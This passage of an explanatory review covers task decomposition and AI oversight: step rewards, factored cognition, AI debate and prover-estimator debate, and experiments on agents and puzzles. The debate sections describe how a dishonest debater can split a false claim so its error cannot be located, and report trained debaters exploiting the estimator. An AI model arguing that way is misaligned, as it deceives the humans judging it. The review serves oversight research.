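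A second result concerns step rewards derived from outcomes. To score a step without a human labeller, developers have a model finish the task many times from that point and count the successes. How they use the count matters. Suppose the model is mediocre and starts by picking the left or the right route equally often. The left route succeeds 60% of the time whatever the next move is. The right route always succeeds if the next move is correct, but the model finds that move only 10% of the time. A better model could learn to find it every time, so the right route is the better choice.

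| Score for each step | Left route | Right route, with the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the step | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 |
| Change in success rate | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.90 = 0.65 |

Adding up success rates favours the left route, because it rewards the system for being in a promising position at every step. Adding up the changes gives the final success rate minus the 35% at the start, so it favours the right route. Researchers call the success rate a Q-value and the change an advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding advantages preserves the best policy whichever model completes the remaining steps. They also construct a task in which rewarding Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

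### Product, minimum and mean

Even accurate step scores can rank solutions wrongly if the rule for combining them does not suit the argument. The table below shows a reward model's scores for solution A, split first into three steps and then into twelve, and for two rival solutions.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in three steps | 0.95 each | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
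| A in twelve steps | 0.95 each | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B in three steps | 0.90 each | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C in twelve steps | eleven at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Under the product, A loses to B once A is cut more finely. Under the minimum and the mean, A wins with either division. But the mean also puts C ahead of B, even though C contains a step that is almost certainly wrong, because C's easy correct steps dilute the error. If C had only two good steps besides the bad one, its mean would be 0.69 and it would lose to B.

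The error in A's second score comes more from the reward model than from multiplying the step scores. The chance that a whole solution is right equals the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given the first, and so on, even when errors are related. Cutting a 95% step into four should therefore give steps of about 98.7% each, just as dividing an agent's task more finely raises its accuracy per step. A reward model that still gives each smaller step 95% is not calibrated to the smaller size. Developers can test for this by dividing the same solutions into coarse and fine steps, scoring both versions, and checking whether the products agree.

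Using the minimum step score also misjudges long solutions, though less obviously. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 2% of good steps a very low score. A sound three-step solution then has a 6% chance of containing at least one such step, and a sound twelve-step solution has a 22% chance. The minimum is also 0.90 whether a solution has one step scored 0.90 or twelve. If errors are independent, the solution with twelve such steps has only a 28% chance of being entirely right.

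Some arguments don't need every step to be sound. Suppose five independent studies support a drug, each has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the conclusion stands as long as three are sound. Multiplying the studies' chances of being sound gives 59%, but the conclusion has a 99% chance of standing. Multiplication works for a proof, where one bad step invalidates the whole, but it greatly underestimates the strength of a case built on overlapping evidence. An evaluator can't tell from the step scores alone which kind of argument they came from.

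### The factored cognition hypothesis

A maths solution comes with steps that a judge can read one at a time, but a question such as which vaccine policy a country should adopt does not, so somebody has to create them. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard questions in general can be broken into such steps. It rests on three premises: hard questions split into easier ones, each part can be answered with little knowledge of the rest, and errors in the parts do not accumulate into a wrong answer.

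Ought sees splitting a hard question as another task that a helper can do. A person who doesn't know how to divide a problem can first ask a helper for a plan, then hand out its parts.

Critics reply that people with experience of companies rarely find intellectual work so easy to divide. Factories divide production well, but only after somebody has worked out the product's parts. The hypothesis is also demanding because the parts must be divisible too. If 99% of subquestions can be divided successfully and an answer needs 500 of them, the chance that all 500 work is under 1%. A helper who gets stuck can sometimes try another route, so one failure doesn't always ruin the answer. For example, Ought's procedure for the question about iron supplements ends by loosening the question and searching again if no study passes the checks.

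Some knowledge may not be divisible into steps. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may correctly recognise a rare disease without being able to give reasons that a stranger could check one by one. Splitting the question "what does this patient have?" into small parts would discard the experience that makes the doctor's judgement valuable.

**Parts need little context.** Critics can point to engineering teams on this condition. Ten people can design a machine that none of them could design alone, but they spend much of their time explaining their parts to one another. An engineer assigned only to stop a phone overheating may design a better heat sink, even if it would be cheaper to change the software that keeps the processor busy. If a hundred people replaced the ten, each with a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough of the design to notice the cheaper solution.

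Defenders answer that copies of an AI system, unlike employees, have no rival departments or careers, and that developers can perfect one method of working together and use it for every copy. This addresses office politics well but is less convincing for the overheating phone, because even a cooperative copy still lacks information that another copy has found. Giving every copy more of the background helps but takes more computation. In the sharded grading study, every AI judge read the whole submission, which works as long as the submission fits in one judge's context window.

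A judge who sees only parts can also miss a property, including a safety property, that only the whole has.

**Errors must not accumulate across steps.** By the pⁿ formula, a chain of 100 answers that are each 90% reliable is almost never entirely correct. The usual remedy is to have several helpers answer each part and take the majority answer, but this relies on their errors being independent. With nine independent helpers, each part becomes 99.9% reliable and the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. Copies of one model tend to misunderstand the same things, and a majority vote then repeats the error and makes it look more certain. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only a little in a task that required keeping a running total.

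Selection can make matters worse. If a helper at each level passes on the most convincing of several answers, a wrong but persuasive answer can get further up than a correct but less convincing one, even if every helper is honest.

The three premises seem most plausible together for work like a literature review, where the parts are similar and many can fail without changing the conclusion. They seem least plausible for new research, where finding the right parts is often most of the work.

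### Obfuscated arguments

Debate lets a human judge check a large argument by examining only a small part of it. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. The first system writes the change, and the second, the critic, looks for faults. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function line by line, and the critic disputes a line that relies on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version and settle the dispute without reading anything else.

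The method works only if the critic can find the fault. In 2020, Beth Barnes described one way this can fail, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into parts that all look plausible, so both sides know there is an error but neither can locate it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number, hundreds of digits long, that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this is false for at least one range but has no known efficient way to find out which. Whichever range the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can divide it into ten again. If one claim in ten is false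 at each stage, an honest debater who picks at random for six rounds will reach the error in one debate out of a million.

The judge cannot automatically side with whoever says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, honest argument.

The problem also makes the rules for combining step scores fail. Suppose a careful judge knows that exactly one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong but has no idea which. The judge gives each step a 99% chance of being right. The mean and the minimum of these scores are 99% and the product is 37%, yet the argument is certainly flawed. Each score is reasonable, but separate scores can't show that one of the steps must be wrong.

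According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory. The earlier *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) proposes a method that lets an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For the software change, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which would take much of the effort that debate was supposed to avoid.

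### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a method that doesn't require the critic to find the error. One system, the prover, answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then marks the estimator's probability for the current claim as too high, too low or about right, and chooses which subclaim to examine next. The process repeats until the claims are small enough for a person to judge.

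The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the estimator gave a claim an 80% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50%. If the prover had said 80% was too high, it gains 0.3 points on average, multiplied by that round's weight, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover would have lost that amount if it had said 80% was too low. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. The weights increase each round, so an estimator that misjudges an honest prover early on loses more when the inconsistency is revealed than it gained before.

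The prover now gains very little from an obfuscated argument. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Because it also gives probabilities for combinations of answers, it can represent the fact that exactly one is false, which separate step scores leave out. The prover has to pick a subclaim and predict how the estimator is wrong about it, but it has no more information than the estimator does.

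The main theorem has two halves. The first, called completeness, concerns an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a suitably stable argument. On nearly all questions, it can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points against any estimator, where d sets the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. The second half, soundness, says that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score to at most

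(share of questions answered correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. With a small enough margin, a prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can get little more than 60% of the honest prover's guaranteed score, so it pays to be right.

Stability is the assumption that matters most in practice. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subanswer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are related. For a proof with five necessary steps, ρ is 5, because one randomly placed error gives each step only a 20% chance of being wrong but always invalidates the proof. For the five studies of a drug, three have to fail before the conclusion changes, so ρ is 5/3. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own example, two-thirds of the literature supports a drug and the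 question is what the majority of studies show, which gives a ρ of 4 regardless of the number of studies.

The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d. With six levels and five subclaims per claim, that means about 21 debates for arguments like the five studies and 15,625 for arguments like the proof. For the proof, this is no better than choosing subclaims at random. Prover-estimator debate therefore helps most with conclusions that rest on overlapping evidence, and least with long chains in which every step must hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

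Without stability, the estimator can still keep a dishonest prover's score low, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a correct argument. This is the safer way for the protocol to fail, but a developer using it might reject sound research because the argument was unstable, and would have no way to tell that research from an obfuscated falsehood.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their upper limit on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on the questions for which debate is intended, and developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. The theorem also assumes sound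 human judgment in the last round, and protecting debate against systematic human error remains an open problem. The 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use. The argument requires a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and the protocol the paper proposes relies on a stability assumption. The safety case therefore depends partly on whether important questions have stable arguments, and nobody has yet measured how often they do.

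The first attempt to train such debaters failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to debate answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than becoming more truthful. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the honest strategy even when it is the best one in the game.

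That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of the theorem. Models this small struggle with the task itself, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas in the theorem it competes directly against the prover for points. They also tried to meet the stability requirement by taking a majority vote over repeated checks of the final subclaims. Voting makes those verdicts more reliable, but it does not stop an argument from failing when a single subclaim is false.

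## Experiments that give AI the same work whole and in pieces

An agent that does each stage of a job well separately may still fail at the whole job. Experiments that keep the work the same and change only the size of the pieces can measure that gap and help locate its cause.

### A fly experiment in seven stages

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the analysis behind a real type of neuroscience experiment. Researchers use light to switch chosen nerve cells in fruit flies on or off, film the flies, and ask whether the switching changes how long each foot stays on the ground as they walk.

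The analysis uses seven programs to get from the video to an answer. They track each fly's body, convert the tracks to common coordinates, locate 21 points on the body and legs, calculate features such as speed, detect when a fly is walking, divide each leg's movement into swing (foot in the air) and stance (foot on the ground), and compare ten genetic lines of flies with a control group. Writing one of these programs takes a scientist from a few hours to months.

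The researchers set the work in three ways. In the single-stage tests, an agent received suitable inputs and wrote one program. In the first end-to-end version, the agent received the raw data and instructions for all seven stages, and in the second, it received the raw data and a description of the scientific goal. Agents made three attempts at each version. They developed their programs on a small sample, and the researchers ran them on the full dataset. For most stages, passing required results close to those of the scientists' own tools on at least 95% of the recordings.

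Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4, did both the single-stage and the end-to-end work. The table gives their passes out of three. Two stages have no end-to-end result because the researchers could not score them without correct tracking.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, end-to-end with all instructions | Codex, alone | Codex, end-to-end with all instructions |
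|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common coordinates | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Body and leg points | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Movement features | 3 | – | 3 | – |
| Walking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swing and stance | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Statistical comparison | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both agents could pass the statistical comparison when it was the whole task, but neither passed it in any of their 12 end-to-end attempts. The partial scores overstate the agents' performance. With all the instructions, Claude Code got 47% of the fly lines right and Codex 30%, but across the 12 attempts the agents found only 1 of 48 real effects. That is four real effects per attempt, so an agent that reported no effect in any of the ten lines would apparently have scored about 60%.

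The end-to-end failures alone provide little evidence about long tasks. No agent passed body tracking even as a separate task, and failure at one stage can ruin every later stage. An evaluator who knew only the single-stage results would have predicted the end-to-end failures.

### Inherited errors and worse work

The last stage can fail either because the agent's earlier programs pass it bad data or because the agent wrote a bad program for that stage. To separate these causes, Horstmann and colleagues reran the programs that the agents had written end-to-end with full instructions, first with correct body tracking, then with correct inputs from every stage before the last.

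| Test of the statistical comparison | Claude Code: passes, share of lines right | Codex: passes, share of lines right |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, goal only | 0 of 3, 47% | 0 of 3, 23% |
| End-to-end, all instructions | 0 of 3, 47% | 0 of 3, 30% |
| The same programs with correct tracking | 0 of 3, 53% | 0 of 3, 33% |
| The same programs with all earlier inputs correct | 2 of 3, 93% | 1 of 3, 83% |
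| As a single stage | 3 of 3, 100% | 1 of 3, 73% |

Giving the agents correct tracking alone produced no passes, probably because the swing-and-stance stage was still broken. Neither agent had ever passed that stage, even in isolation, and the final comparison depends on measuring stances. The study did not include a run that corrected only the swing-and-stance labels, which would have tested this explanation.

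Correct inputs at every earlier stage improved the results substantially. The final programs were unchanged, so the improvement must come from the data they received. For Claude Code, removing inherited errors raised the score from 47% to 93%, and the remaining seven points up to the single-stage score could reflect a worse final program. Codex did at least as well with correct inputs as on the single stage, so there is no sign that its final program was worse.

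The length of the task can still hurt performance. The bad inputs came from the agents' own earlier programs, some of which were worse than the ones the same agents had written in isolation. The researchers scored three stages (common coordinates, body and leg points, and walking) independently of anything upstream, so bad inputs can't explain why the two agents together passed 16 of 18 attempts at these stages in isolation but only 5 of 18 end-to-end.

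The agents also put less work into each stage when all seven were combined in one task. Claude Code wrote about 197,000 tokens when the stages were separate tasks, and Codex about 184,000 (both are sums of the averages for each stage). With the same instructions in one task, they wrote 89,000 and 70,000. Claude Code trained the networks that locate body points for fewer rounds, and Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had always used when the stages were separate.

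Some of the decline came from formatting errors. Nearly half of the agents' model files for body points and walking did not follow the required format, so the researchers could not evaluate them. This may account for most of the eight end-to-end failures at those two stages. A supervisor who checked the format after each stage could have easily caught such mistakes, whereas an agent that produces poor science would need more help.

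Agents with all seven sets of instructions still failed the final stage every time, so finding the stages does not seem to have been the main difficulty. Agents that knew only the goal merged stages or replaced them with cruder methods, and the most drastic merger produced only one correct line in ten.

Three attempts per test are too few to settle the smaller differences. If an agent passes five of six attempts and the failure falls at random, it will be in the gold-input runs rather than the single-stage runs half the time. Claude Code's 2 of 3 against 3 of 3 is therefore no real evidence of a worse final program. Even its drop from 3 of 3 alone to 0 of 3 end-to-end would happen one time in 20 if three passes fell at random among six attempts. The pooled fall from 16 to 5 passes is more convincing, although the stages within one end-to-end attempt are not independent. The study also covers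 only one pipeline.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

When an agent fails at a scientific task, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the task's length or the difficulty of some part of it. Puzzles give researchers more control. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work without changing the rules.

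*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested early-2025 reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, by asking them to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, they began writing less before answering, though they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution method made no meaningful difference.

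The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills. Critics replied that much of the collapse came from the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. In one replication, a model said it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. An automatic scorer counts this as a failure to solve the puzzle.
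- Another puzzle in the study, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution in its larger versions. The scoring still counted every answer to them as a failure.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several of the models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

The objection about the river puzzle was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger versions in their revision. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen accepts that the collapse began well before the models reached those limits, and suggests that they cut their answers short. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting an answer short would not make the moves already listed wrong.

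The program is better evidence of a different ability. It shows that the models could state the method, which may be easy because the solution is so well known, whereas writing out 255 moves tests whether they can carry it out. The program is the better request for someone who wants an answer, but the list is needed to find out whether a model can follow a procedure for hundreds of steps without outside tools.

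Compounding errors alone could also produce a sharp collapse. At a constant 99.5% accuracy per move, the success rate would fall from 86% with five disks to 28% with eight and under 1% with ten. But the models' accuracy was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but with 12 disks it made an error before move 50.

### A million moves without an error

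Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and made a separate call for each move instead of asking for the whole list. Each call contained the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and ordinary software passed both to the next call.

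A single error among a million moves ruins the solution, so the researchers had the model answer several times for each move and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

The effect of this rule follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

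p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first probability is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times the second. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the right answer's total chance of winning is also (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times the wrong answer's. One of them must eventually win, so the two chances add up to 1, which gives

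chance that a step succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the puzzle. With p at 99%, the results for 20 disks are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move after voting | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
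| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about one vote per move and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. The model's actual error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, so Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three. The run still needed more than three million calls.

Voting works best on small pieces because the votes have to match. At 99% accuracy per move, only about one in 23,000 answers covering 1,000 moves would be entirely right. The errors would also differ from one answer to the next, so it could take a very long time for any answer to build up a lead. With one move per call, most votes agree right away. The error rate per move also stayed steady as the researchers added disks, since no call included a long history.

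The formula depends on independent errors, but the same step got two wrong votes in a row more often than chance would predict. The researchers reduced this correlation by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of wrong answers to that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

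Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into moves and gave the model the strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. The run shows that a small model can apply a simple rule to one position very reliably, and that voting can make a million such applications reliable enough to chain together, but it does not show that the model could have found the rule, divided the puzzle or kept track of a million moves by itself. The researchers likewise distinguish between having an insight and executing it.

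The two studies are compatible because one asked a model to carry out a long procedure in a single answer, while the other asked it to take one step and left the rest to software. Supplying the strategy can't fully explain the different results, because Shojaee and colleagues also tried that, without success. But the studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dividing the work into smaller pieces.

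Meyerson and colleagues also had a model break down multiplication problems itself. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly split each problem into two simpler ones, with votes on how to split it and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This experiment is more relevant to work that nobody has divided in advance, although there is a well-known way to break arithmetic into smaller steps.

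### When the smallest piece is too small

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) ran the cleaner comparison in *LEAD*, giving the same models the same puzzles and strategy and changing only how the models carried out the strategy. In one version, a model wrote the whole solution in one answer. In the second, it wrote as many moves as it could, then started afresh from the position it had reached. In the third, it made one move per call.

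One move per call generally worked best. Restarting also keeps the context short but did less well, which suggests that isolating the moves itself helps. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

The advantage of tiny steps depended on the puzzle. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi was about equally easy for a given model. Pushkin and Abbé also used Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a line. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. Most of these moves were easy, but once n reached 12, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few positions.

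Voting makes errors more likely at such positions. If a model has a 40% chance of choosing the right move and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the formula gives the right move a 23% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and under 2% when it needs a lead of ten. A system that can make a million easy moves can therefore fail on a puzzle of fewer than 200 moves if one of them is hard for the model, and its average accuracy per step would not reveal this.

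A model that sees only one position also cannot notice that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by making the pieces slightly larger when necessary. Their system asks for several votes on a single move. If the votes disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system counts what these plans imply for the disputed move. Planning ahead lets the model discover that a move that looks good causes problems later. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, whereas one move per call failed beyond n = 11.

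Planning eight moves slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy positions and raised it on the hardest ones, so no single step size was best throughout the puzzle. The remedy also depends on votes disagreeing. If a model makes the same mistake 95% of the time, 13 votes will be unanimously wrong about half the time, and in those cases the system won't look ahead. Different models struggled with largely different positions, so adding votes from a second model might help where more votes from the first would not.

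A similar trade-off arises within a single answer, when a model writes out its reasoning. *When More Is Less* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is an optimal number of reasoning steps, and that adding more lowers accuracy. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose splitting a problem into N steps makes each step easier, but every step brings a small risk of a slip. Let the chance of success be

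exp(−(0.64 ÷ N + 0.01 × N))

The first term is the risk from steps that are too difficult, and the second is the risk from having many steps. The success rate is 52% with one step, 85% with eight, and 52% again with 64. If the problem becomes four times as hard, so that 0.64 rises to 2.56, the best number of steps doubles from eight to 16. The numbers are invented, but they show why reasoning in more steps can help on one problem and hurt on another.

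Shojaee and colleagues saw something similar in their puzzles. On easy ones, reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, while ordinary models did as well or better with less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the extra reasoning helped. Similarly, in the million-move run, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Length may not have caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong also tends to write more.

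### What the model no longer has to do

Dividing a task can also raise a score by taking work away from the model. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tests this with software for editing 3D scenes. A user types a request in ordinary language, such as to make one character's hat larger. The system has to identify the object, choose the operation, fill in values such as the new size, and separate requests that contain several edits. It also has to name unlabeled parts of the scene.

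Gowda compared nine models, ranging from one with about 0.5 billion parameters that can run on a laptop to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. At first, the models did all the work. Then ordinary code split up clear multi-part requests, and it identified the objects and chose the operations wherever the request was unambiguous. The models still supplied values, handled ambiguous cases and named unlabelled parts.

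| Task | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choose the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Separate several edits | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Fill in the values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Name an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

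The gap between the best and worst overall scores shrank from 62 points to 5. The same code identified objects for both the small model and the large one, so equal scores were almost guaranteed. Gowda calls this "parity by construction". The small model itself had not become as good as the large one at identifying objects. The larger models were still better at naming parts, which the code could not do, but the evidence for this is weak because the test had only nine cases, and the gap between 67% and 100% is three of them.

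Filling in values gives better evidence about the models, because they still did that work themselves. The smallest model improved from 68% to 86% when it was given the object and the operation. Before that, 51 of its 88 answers contained no readable operation, and afterwards every answer was readable. The smaller question evidently let the model use an ability it had not shown on the larger one.

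The change also had a drawback for strong models. Fable 5.1 had chosen the right operation every time, but the code that took over that choice was right in only 86% of cases. The model's overall score barely changed, because gains in identifying objects offset this loss. Giving part of a task to fixed code raises the lowest scores, but it can also limit the highest. Somebody also has to write the code and label the objects in advance. Gowda measured the effect in only one kind of software.

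In some experiments, dividing the task does not change the answers. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twenty arithmetic problems such as (a + b) × (c − d), once as a single step and once as a plan with three steps. It got every answer right both ways. Each problem had three reference results, two intermediate and one final. The model's work contained all of them in the three-step version and 37% of them in the single-step version.

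The score depends mainly on whether the researchers had asked for the steps, so that gap is almost no evidence about ability. The single-step version scored just above one in three, probably because an answer without working still contains the final result. The steps may still be useful, as Chen and colleagues argue, because another agent can check or reuse an intermediate result only if it is written down.

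Visible steps are not enough to stop an error from spreading. In other tests, Chen and colleagues introduced faults into a chain of calculations. When a calculation tool failed, Claude worked out the value itself and recovered every time. When the fault was corrupted context, conflicting results or premature action, Claude never reached the right final answer, and trying again repeated the error. These failures were partly a result of the test's design, since each step used the previous result.

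The researchers then gave the model the correct earlier value and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults and ambiguous instructions. With the permission alone, it recovered from 8%.

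## Experiments on rewarding steps or final answers

The two best-known experiments comparing process and outcome supervision seem to contradict each other. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of feedback led to about the same share of right answers. A year later, Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model was clearly better at picking out correct solutions.

### Two early results that seemed to disagree

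Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to solve grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. One version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, which is a form of process supervision. Another was prompted with five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and was trained on those that reached the right answer, after which the cycle was repeated. In the test, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and one was selected by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. People then checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model.

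| What the model learned from | How it settled on an answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

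Learning from final answers reduced accuracy only slightly and needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But it led to more correct answers with faulty reasoning. In one case the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right total for two days. The rates of faulty reasoning are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

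The outcome reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer independently. Training the answer-only model on these scores instead of the answer key cut faulty working from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, since in maths a bad step rarely leads to a right answer.

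Lightman and colleagues used harder problems from mathematics competitions and did not use rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%, while a majority vote was correct for 69.6%.

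The closest equivalent in the earlier study is the pair of rows in which only the reward model differs. The process reward model came out ahead there too, but by 0.7 points instead of 5.8. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, while Lightman and colleagues had about 800,000. Lightman and colleagues also used competition problems, which leave more room for a solution to go wrong in ways that are hard to see from the answer. And they selected from 1,860 solutions instead of 96, which gives a reward model more chances to favor a persuasive wrong one. They found that the process model's lead grew with the number of solutions. Because all of these factors changed at once, the two studies can't show which mattered most.

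The two studies also measured different things. The earlier study's large effect was on the reasoning behind correct answers, which the later study's main test did not examine.

Lightman and colleagues' main comparison had a weakness, because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. They ran a smaller experiment in which a large process reward model replaced the human labellers, so that step labels and final-answer labels could cover the same solutions. Training on step labels still gave better results.

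### How steps get their labels

Annotators for Uesato and colleagues marked the first step that contained a major mistake, meaning false information or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Even with school problems, the researchers discarded about a fifth of the labels, because some annotators agreed poorly with others and some problems were ambiguous.

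Human labels are expensive, so many developers instead label each step by having a model complete the solution from there several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with eight completions per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A "hard" label marks a step correct if any of the eight completions reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the fraction that do.

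Either way, the label measures the chance of success from that point, which depends on the model's skill and the difficulty of the remaining work as well as on the step. Suppose a step is wrong, but one completion in ten corrects the error or makes a second one that cancels it. At least one of eight completions will then end correctly 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), giving the wrong step a good label. On a hard problem, the model might finish correctly from a sound step only one time in twenty. All eight completions will then fail 66% of the time, and the sound step will be labeled wrong.

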